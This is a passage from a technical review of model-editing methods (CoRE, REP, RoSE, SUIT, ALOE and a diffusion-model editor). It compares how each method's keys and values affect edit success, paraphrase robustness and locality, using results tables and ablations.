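$$\mathcal{L}_{prefix} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{l}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{l} - h_j^{l}\|^2$$

to the loss, where $L$ is the number of layers and $D$ the number of entries in a hidden state. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in MEMIT's update.) For $N$ prefixes, the inner sum equals $N$ times the total squared distance of the hidden states from their mean, so the penalty is a measure of variance. It favours values that later layers process similarly whatever text came before.

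The new prefixes change both the averaged key and the value, while the penalty is used only in the search for the value. Adding the penalty therefore leaves the keys unchanged in Llama-3, where the researchers edited a single layer. An ablation with 1,000 edits compares MEMIT, the new prefixes alone, and the prefixes with the penalty. It uses the 50-token scoring rule, and the context columns use CHED's distracting sentences.

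| Model | Method | No context | Old object's neighbour | Old object itself | Paraphrase score | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 90.9% | 72.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | New prefixes | 92.7% | 80.1% | 49.8% | 79.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prefixes and penalty | 92.4% | 83.1% | 55.4% | 79.7% | 34.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 86.5% | 71.0% | 50.5% | 72.3% | 25.9% |
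| Mistral-7B-Instruct | New prefixes | 86.6% | 74.2% | 58.8% | 71.8% | 24.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Prefixes and penalty | 88.3% | 79.8% | 63.0% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 92.8% | 69.3% | 48.9% | 64.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-J | New prefixes | 94.3% | 76.0% | 54.3% | 66.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-J | Prefixes and penalty | 93.8% | 76.7% | 59.0% | 68.7% | 24.8% |

When the prompt followed a sentence containing a neighbour of the old object, the full method's success rate was 7 to 10 points higher than MEMIT's. Without context, the gain was less than 2 points, so the method mainly improves robustness to context. Specificity stayed within half a point of MEMIT's in the two newer models and fell by 1.5 points in GPT-J.

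The contributions of the new prefixes and the penalty vary by model. With the old object's neighbours, the new prefixes account for 7.4 of the 10.4 points gained in Llama-3 and nearly all the gain in GPT-J, but only 3.2 of the 8.8 points in Mistral. On Mistral's paraphrases, the new prefixes alone did slightly worse than MEMIT, so the entire gain comes from the penalty.

In Llama-3, the gains from the penalty must come from the value. The same is probably true in Mistral and GPT-J, although they have several edited layers, so changing the value also slightly changes the keys in the higher ones. The gains from the new prefixes could come from either the key or the value. To separate the two effects, someone could average the key over CoRE's prefixes while optimizing the value with MEMIT's, then do the reverse. The ablation also lacks a version with MEMIT's prefixes and the penalty, so it doesn't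 show whether the penalty would work without the new prefixes.

The value may matter more than the key here, because CHED's sentences harm edits mainly by bringing back the old answer. A search that includes prefixes naming the old object has to find a value that produces the new answer even after those prefixes. Averaging the key over the same prefixes can't counter the old answer in this way, since the key only determines how much of the value the model receives.

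CoRE also improves success after text that doesn't resemble its own prefixes. In a test that checked only the first ten generated tokens, success after completely random sentences rose from 92.4% with MEMIT to 95.4% with CoRE in plain text, and from 87.4% to 92.2% when the sentences were in the user's turn. The gain was larger with distracting sentences in the user's turn, where success rose from 73.9% to 84.9%.

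The researchers attribute CoRE's robustness partly to attention. In Llama-3, the old object's neighbour received the most attention of any word in the context in 58% of cases after editing with CoRE, compared with 59% after editing with MEMIT. This difference of about one point is too small to explain a 10-point gain in success. The difference was larger in the user's turn, where the figures were 66% for CoRE and 70% for MEMIT.

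CoRE doesn't solve the problem even for contexts like those it was optimized on. Five of its 15 prefixes contain the old object, yet when a test sentence contained that object, Llama-3 still failed on 45% of the edits. Some of these failures probably come from the strict scoring rule.

This is hard to improve by strengthening the penalty. As the researchers increased its weight, success without context tended to fall, while general abilities improved and repetition decreased. The best weight also varied widely across models, from 0.1 in Mistral to 0.0002 in GPT-J.

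In GPT-J, other methods did as well as CoRE without relevant prefixes. After sentences with the old object's neighbours, PMET succeeded on 76.6% of the edits and CoRE on 76.7%. PMET also had a higher paraphrase score (70.4%) and higher specificity (26.8%). An edit can therefore be made more robust to context without better prefixes.

CoRE made little difference on zsRE when no context was added. In Llama-3 it raised efficacy from 48.7% to 50.0% and success on reworded questions from 44.6% to 46.0%. Success on reworded questions was 35.4% for both methods in Mistral, and CoRE lowered it from 37.4% to 36.7% in GPT-J.

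## Experiments that change the key by other means

Changing the prefixes usually changes both the key and the value. A cleaner test of whether a mismatched key makes edits fail would change only the key that reaches the edited weights, keeping the weights and the value fixed. Yan and colleagues come closest to this with Robust Edit Pathway (REP), a small trained network, or adapter, that moves the keys of a subject's other names towards the edit key. Three later methods change how the update compares keys, which part of the edit key it uses, or what triggers the new value.

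### Moving the keys of other names

REP sits just before the edited matrix. For the key $k$ at any token, it computes

$$\hat k = k + f_{gate}(k)\,f_{proj}(k).$$

The projection $f_{proj}$ computes a change to the key, and the gate $f_{gate}$ outputs a single number per token that scales this change. At test time, the adapter changes the key only if the gate's output exceeds a threshold, which was 0.9 in the experiments.

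The edit itself is an ordinary ROME or MEMIT edit. Yan and colleagues trained the adapter on half of the generated names for each subject, placed in several contexts and prompts, and kept the other half for testing. Training uses the keys of these names but not the new object. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left|\frac{\hat k_s^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}{\|\hat k_s\|}\right| + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat k_*, k_*),$$

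where $\hat k_s$ is the adapted key of another name and MSE is the mean squared error. The first term rewards whitened similarity to the edit key. It divides by the key's length because the adapter otherwise "cheated" by making the keys longer. The second term keeps the edit key in place, with a weight $\alpha$ of 50,000 according to the main text and 100,000 according to the appendix.

Among keys of a given length, the first term of this loss most rewards the one that points along $C^{-1}k_*$, so the loss doesn't pull other names exactly onto the edit key. In the earlier two-entry example, where $C = \mathrm{diag}(9,1)$ and $k_* = (1,1)$, a key in that direction with the same length as $k_*$ would receive 1.28 times the edit that $k_*$ receives. Training lasts only 10 steps, so the keys may never get that far, but part of REP's benefit could come from a stronger edit. The absolute value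 also rewards a strongly negative similarity, which would reverse the correction. Although the paper describes the training as contrastive, the loss has no term for unrelated subjects, so only the gate protects them.

The table shows success rates on CounterFact in LLaMA-2-7B, without and with the adapter. "Seen" names are those used to train it.

| Score (%) | ROME | MEMIT | EMMET |
|---|---|---|---|
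| Renamed subject, seen | 61.0 → 88.0 | 73.3 → 89.9 | 59.7 → 94.4 |
| Renamed subject, unseen | 62.6 → 75.5 | 73.4 → 84.4 | 60.9 → 82.9 |
| Shuffled subject, seen | 13.0 → 59.9 | 30.0 → 58.9 | 16.3 → 82.7 |
| Shuffled subject, unseen | 13.7 → 28.7 | 32.0 → 45.2 | 16.5 → 42.5 |
| Paraphrase | 63.8 → 66.9 | 71.9 → 74.2 | 63.0 → 68.4 |
| Locality | 96.1 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 93.8 → 92.2 |

The 66.4-point gain in the paper's abstract is for EMMET on shuffled names seen in training. For MEMIT on unseen shuffled names, the paper reports a gain of 31.5 points, but the two scores differ by only 13.2 points.

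With ROME, the adapter recovers 27 of the 39 points lost on seen names and about a third of the loss on unseen names. The edited matrix and the value are the same with and without the adapter, and that value produces the new answer once the key is close enough. So later layers failing to use the new value when the prompt uses another name can't explain all of these failures.

This doesn't show that the model had already linked the names. The adapter also raised success on shuffled names, which aren't names for anything, so it can probably attach an edit to almost any text. If GPT-4o-mini supplied a name that LLaMA-2 had never connected with the subject, moving the name's key would repair that failure too. The results for unseen names are more informative, because the adapter has to generalize to them, but these names come from the same generated lists as the training names and may share words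 with them.

The adapter recovered only 3 of the 36 points ROME had lost on paraphrases, even though the training keys came from several contexts and prompts. Success on unseen long contexts rose from 89.8% to 91.3%. The small gain on paraphrases makes sense if most paraphrase failures come from new words after the name, which leave the key unchanged.

REP lowers locality only slightly in LLaMA-2-7B, but much more in Qwen2-7B, where ROME's locality fell from 95.6% to 91.0%, MEMIT's from 90.3% to 81.8% and EMMET's from 92.5% to 76.4%. EMMET's success on unseen shuffled names in the same model rose from 30.0% to 87.1%, almost as high as on seen ones. The gate evidently opened for many keys that had little to do with the subject. Raising the gate's threshold improved locality, but raising it too far lowered success on renamed subjects.

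On zsRE, the adapter raised ROME's success on unseen names in LLaMA-2-7B from 44.2% to 58.0% with no loss of locality, but raised MEMIT's only from 54.5% to 56.2%. It also weakened some edits on their own prompts, and in Mistral-7B, ROME's efficacy fell from 97.2% to 93.1%. Yan and colleagues edited one fact at a time, so it is unclear how adapters for many facts would affect one another.

### Changing how the update compares keys

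RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing), Liu and colleagues' method, keeps the model's keys unchanged and replaces $C$ with the identity matrix. In their measurements, this replacement reduced the difference between an edit's effect on a statement and its effect on a question about the same fact. RoSE also fits the value over eight prompt templates per relation instead of one. It uses the same edited layers, number of optimization steps and learning rate as the baseline, MEMIT-Merge.

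For a single edited key, RoSE's update adds

$$\Delta k = \frac{k^{\top}k_*}{1+\|k_*\|^2}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

to the output for a test key $k$. The edit key itself receives $\|k_*\|^2/(1+\|k_*\|^2)$ of the correction, which is 80% if its squared length is 4. In MEMIT, this fraction depends on the weight $\lambda$ and the key's whitened length instead. Replacing $C$ therefore changes how strong the edit is as well as how it reacts to a change of wording, so a higher score doesn't prove that whitening was the problem.

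Liu and colleagues edited several facts about each subject from S2RKE and tested them with 2,000 questions, each preceded by instructions such as a request for a short answer. They had a language model write the questions. Some of the questions probably also changed the subject's name, since the paper's example turns "Apple" into "Apple Inc."

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Locality |
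|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Unedited | 26.0% | 38.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RoSE | 86.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unedited | 22.4% | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 75.1% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RoSE | 87.3% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

On plain statements, RoSE and MEMIT-Merge had almost the same efficacy in the Qwen model (98.9% and 99.2%). Switching from statements to instructions therefore lowered MEMIT-Merge's efficacy by about 24 points and RoSE's by about 12. The unedited models already gave the new object on about 40% of the paraphrase questions, which makes the paraphrase scores less impressive.

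In an ablation, Liu and colleagues removed each of RoSE's two parts in turn. They report the scores only in a chart, but say that removing either part lowered both efficacy and the paraphrase score, and that either part alone still did better than MEMIT-Merge. The version that keeps $C$ compares keys exactly as MEMIT-Merge does, so its advantage must come from fitting the value over more prompts. The way the update compares keys can therefore explain only part of the failures on instructions.

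The ablation also counts against the paper's criterion, which compares the activation deviation with the tolerance radius. In the Qwen model, the identity matrix alone brought the average deviation below MEMIT-Merge's average radius. By this criterion, the other part of RoSE should have made little difference on average, but removing it caused what the paper calls a significant drop. Fitting the value over several templates raised the radius only from 23.3 to somewhat above 27, and two templates were enough to achieve this.

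Dropping $C$ lowered locality by at most half a point compared with MEMIT-Merge, and the difference was 0.1 points in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. These tests mostly use subjects whose keys differ greatly from the edited subject's key. Even with $C$, very similar subjects, such as the two iPhones, were not protected. Long series of edits could be a harder test of omitting $C$. In Llama-3.1, RoSE's overall score, which includes locality, fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

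### Removing what names have in common

Yan and colleagues try to make more keys match the edit key. SUIT (Subspace Knowledge Edit) does nearly the opposite. It removes from the edit key whatever the keys of many names have in common, so that the edit affects fewer other subjects. *SUIT* collects the keys of 10,000 subjects and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these keys are largest overall. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method removes enough of these directions to account for 40% of the keys' total squared length. If the columns of $U$ are the removed directions, the new edit key is

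$$k' = k_* - UU^{\top}k_*.$$

An invented example illustrates the expected effect under an ordinary inner product. Suppose the edit key has squared length 1, with 0.4 in the shared directions and 0.6 specific to the name. The same name in a reworded prompt and a neighbouring subject both have the same shared part, but the reworded prompt overlaps with the specific part by 80% and the neighbour by only 10%. With the full edit key, the reworded prompt receives $0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88$ of the edit, and the neighbour $0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46$. With $k'$, they receive 0.80 and 0.10. The edit prompt still receives the full edit because the removed part is orthogonal to $k'$.

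The results follow this pattern. SUIT uses AlphaEdit's update formula, and a second part of the method restricts the value. The table shows results for 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, written in batches of 100.

| Version | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| Restricted key only | 96.4% | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Restricted value only | 99.7% | 83.8% | 44.6% |
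| SUIT (both) | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |

Restricting the key alone raised specificity by 44 points and lowered the paraphrase score by 11. The removed directions therefore helped edits carry over to new wordings, but mostly spread them to other subjects. Removing more of these directions raised specificity further but eventually lowered efficacy and the paraphrase score.

*SUIT* supports this by measuring how much of an update's effect passes through the shared directions, by squared length, in the first edited layer. The share was 46% on the edit prompts and 81% on neighbouring facts for AlphaEdit, compared with 0.4% and 2% for SUIT. However, SUIT also removes some information about the subject, because the removed part of the key differs somewhat between names. Across 5,000 CounterFact subjects, it varied about 40% as much as the part that SUIT keeps.

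The restricted value makes up for the loss on paraphrases. It confines the change in the hidden state to two directions, one intended to raise the new object's logit and the other to lower the old one's. This restriction lowered the paraphrase score by 5 points with the ordinary key but raised it by 12 with the restricted key. The paper's only explanation is that the two parts complement each other. One possible reason is that a thousand narrow corrections interfere less with one another when their keys also overlap less. The edits in the last two key-restricted rows compute keys in the same way, so a better value can recover paraphrases without a better match between keys.

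The complete SUIT method does about as well as AlphaEdit on paraphrases. In GPT-J, SUIT scored 94.6% and AlphaEdit 95.0%, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both scored 91.6%. On zsRE, SUIT scored 3 to 4 points lower than AlphaEdit in Llama-3 and GPT-J and 2 points higher in Qwen2.5. SUIT's main benefit is specificity, which was 19 to 43 points higher than AlphaEdit's on CounterFact across the three models.

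### A learned address

ROME's edit key does two jobs. Training has already fixed which texts produce a similar key, and the update then uses that similarity to spread the new value. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, separate the two by giving each edit an "address", which sets where the edit applies, and a "write", which carries the new fact. Their method, published in September 2026, leaves the original matrix unchanged and adds a gated term for each edit inside one MLP layer. With $a_i$ for the address and $u_i$ for the write of edit $i$, the layer's output becomes

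$$Wk + \sum_i g_i(k)\,u_i, \qquad g_i(k) = \phi\!\left(\kappa_i\left(a_i^{\top}\frac{k}{\|k\|} - \theta_i\right)\right).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a threshold, $\kappa_i$ sets how sharply the gate opens, and $\phi$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and is exactly zero for poor matches. A key with a tenth of the required similarity receives a tenth of the edit in ROME, but would normally receive none of it in ALOE.

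The address also covers more than the subject. Li and colleagues train it with rewordings of the request, prompts that the edit should leave alone, and prompts about the same subject but another relation. It can therefore distinguish a request about a person's birthplace from one about their employer, which a key read at the end of the name can't do if the text up to that point is the same. They then have the model generate text from each request, and they adjust the address to fit the internal states that occur. Next, they set the threshold so that, where possible, the gate's value is 0.9 for the worst-matching state that should open it and zero for every state that should not. Finally, they fit the writes.

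Li and colleagues tested ALOE on three models and three datasets, editing 839 to 1,301 facts at once. Efficacy was between 95.5% and 99.9% and locality between 98.1% and 100%, but success on reworded requests was only 21.7% to 47.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit succeeded on 80% to 90% of the rewordings, but its locality was between 33% and 58%. On zsRE in Llama-2-7B, however, AlphaEdit did well on both measures, with 89.1% success on rewordings and 100% locality, while ALOE succeeded on 46.4% of rewordings.

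Many of ALOE's failures arise at the gate. In 256 CounterFact cases in Llama-3.1, the correct gate averaged 0.860 for the original request and 0.057 for a rewording. Most rewordings received too little of the new value for a better write to have helped. This is a clear address mismatch, although ALOE's sharp gate makes such a mismatch more damaging than it would be in ROME.

The learned addresses did much better in an earlier test on prepared prompts, so an address that works there can evidently still fail as a gate in the running model. On subjects left out of training, the learned addresses recognized 99.1% of matching queries, compared with 18.0% for the model's raw internal states. The raw states' low score does not mean that they identify subjects poorly, because the test was to separate different relations of the same subject.

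Li and colleagues then removed one stage of the construction at a time, keeping the data, the layer and the budget for fitting the writes fixed. Removing the adjustment to generated text lowered efficacy by 55.0 points. Removing the gate calibration lowered efficacy by 24.8 points and locality by 96.5, but slightly raised success on rewordings. Poor addressing can therefore ruin an edit even when the budget for fitting the writes is unchanged.

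The paper also concludes that a write can fail even when the address is correct. It bases this on the finding that the learned addresses separated prompts equally well in several model families, while the accuracy of the final answers did not hold up equally well. It is plausible that two such different parts can fail separately, but the paper doesn't give success rates for open and closed gates, which would test this directly. The averages suggest that the division isn't clean. If an open gate has a value of about 0.86 and all others are at zero, an average of 0.057 means that about 7% of rewordings open the gate. Yet in every setting at least 21.7% of rewordings succeeded, so a partly open gate must sometimes be enough, or the write takes effect at another token.

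### Keys without a causal mask

In all these models, the words after a name can't affect the key at its last token. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) studies what happens without that restriction, mainly in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model.

One experiment repeated causal tracing with the subject hidden behind mask tokens instead of noise. Restoring the attention output of the first layer recovered 24% of the lost probability, restoring the MLPs in the next eight layers recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. The MLPs therefore still account for much of the recovery, but the first attention layer has already changed their input.

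To find out what that layer contributes, Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend to only one kind of token at a time.

| What the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer | Share of the layer's effect that remained |
|---|---|
| Words of the relation | 84% |
| Other tokens of the subject | 21% |
| The same token only | 3% |
| Mask tokens | 0% |

The last row fits Park and Jo's finding that extra mask tokens after the prompt had little effect on edits. The first row shows a large difference from GPT-style models. In LLaDA, "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" and "Slovenia is part of the continent of" should produce different keys at "Slovenia", so new wording after the name can cause a key mismatch. Averaging keys only over texts placed before the name would miss this variation.

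Guo and colleagues' method, Multi-View Edit, averages keys from copies of the edit statement in which 40% or 70% of the relation's words are masked, and from copies with other text before or after. It then fits a single value that has to work in all of them. Including the masked copies raised success on paraphrases in both LLaDA-8B and a second model, Dream-7B. Locality improved in LLaDA and stayed about the same in Dream. This suggests that averaging helps when the copies vary in the same way as the test prompts. But the copies affect both the key and the value, as ROME's prefixes do, so the improvement may not come from the key alone.

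The method also writes a second association, with its key at the new object, so that the model can recover the subject from a question about the object. Success on such reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Published editors for GPT-style models gained less than three points.

The causal mask also gives the last subject token its advantage over earlier ones. LLaDA has no causal mask, so every token of the name can use the whole name from the first layer on, and there is less reason to edit at the last one. The lookup also isn't limited to the subject. When Guo and colleagues hid the subject and left the object visible, the effects in the early layers appeared at the object's position instead. Without the mask, the key still depends on context, because words on both sides of the name can affect it.
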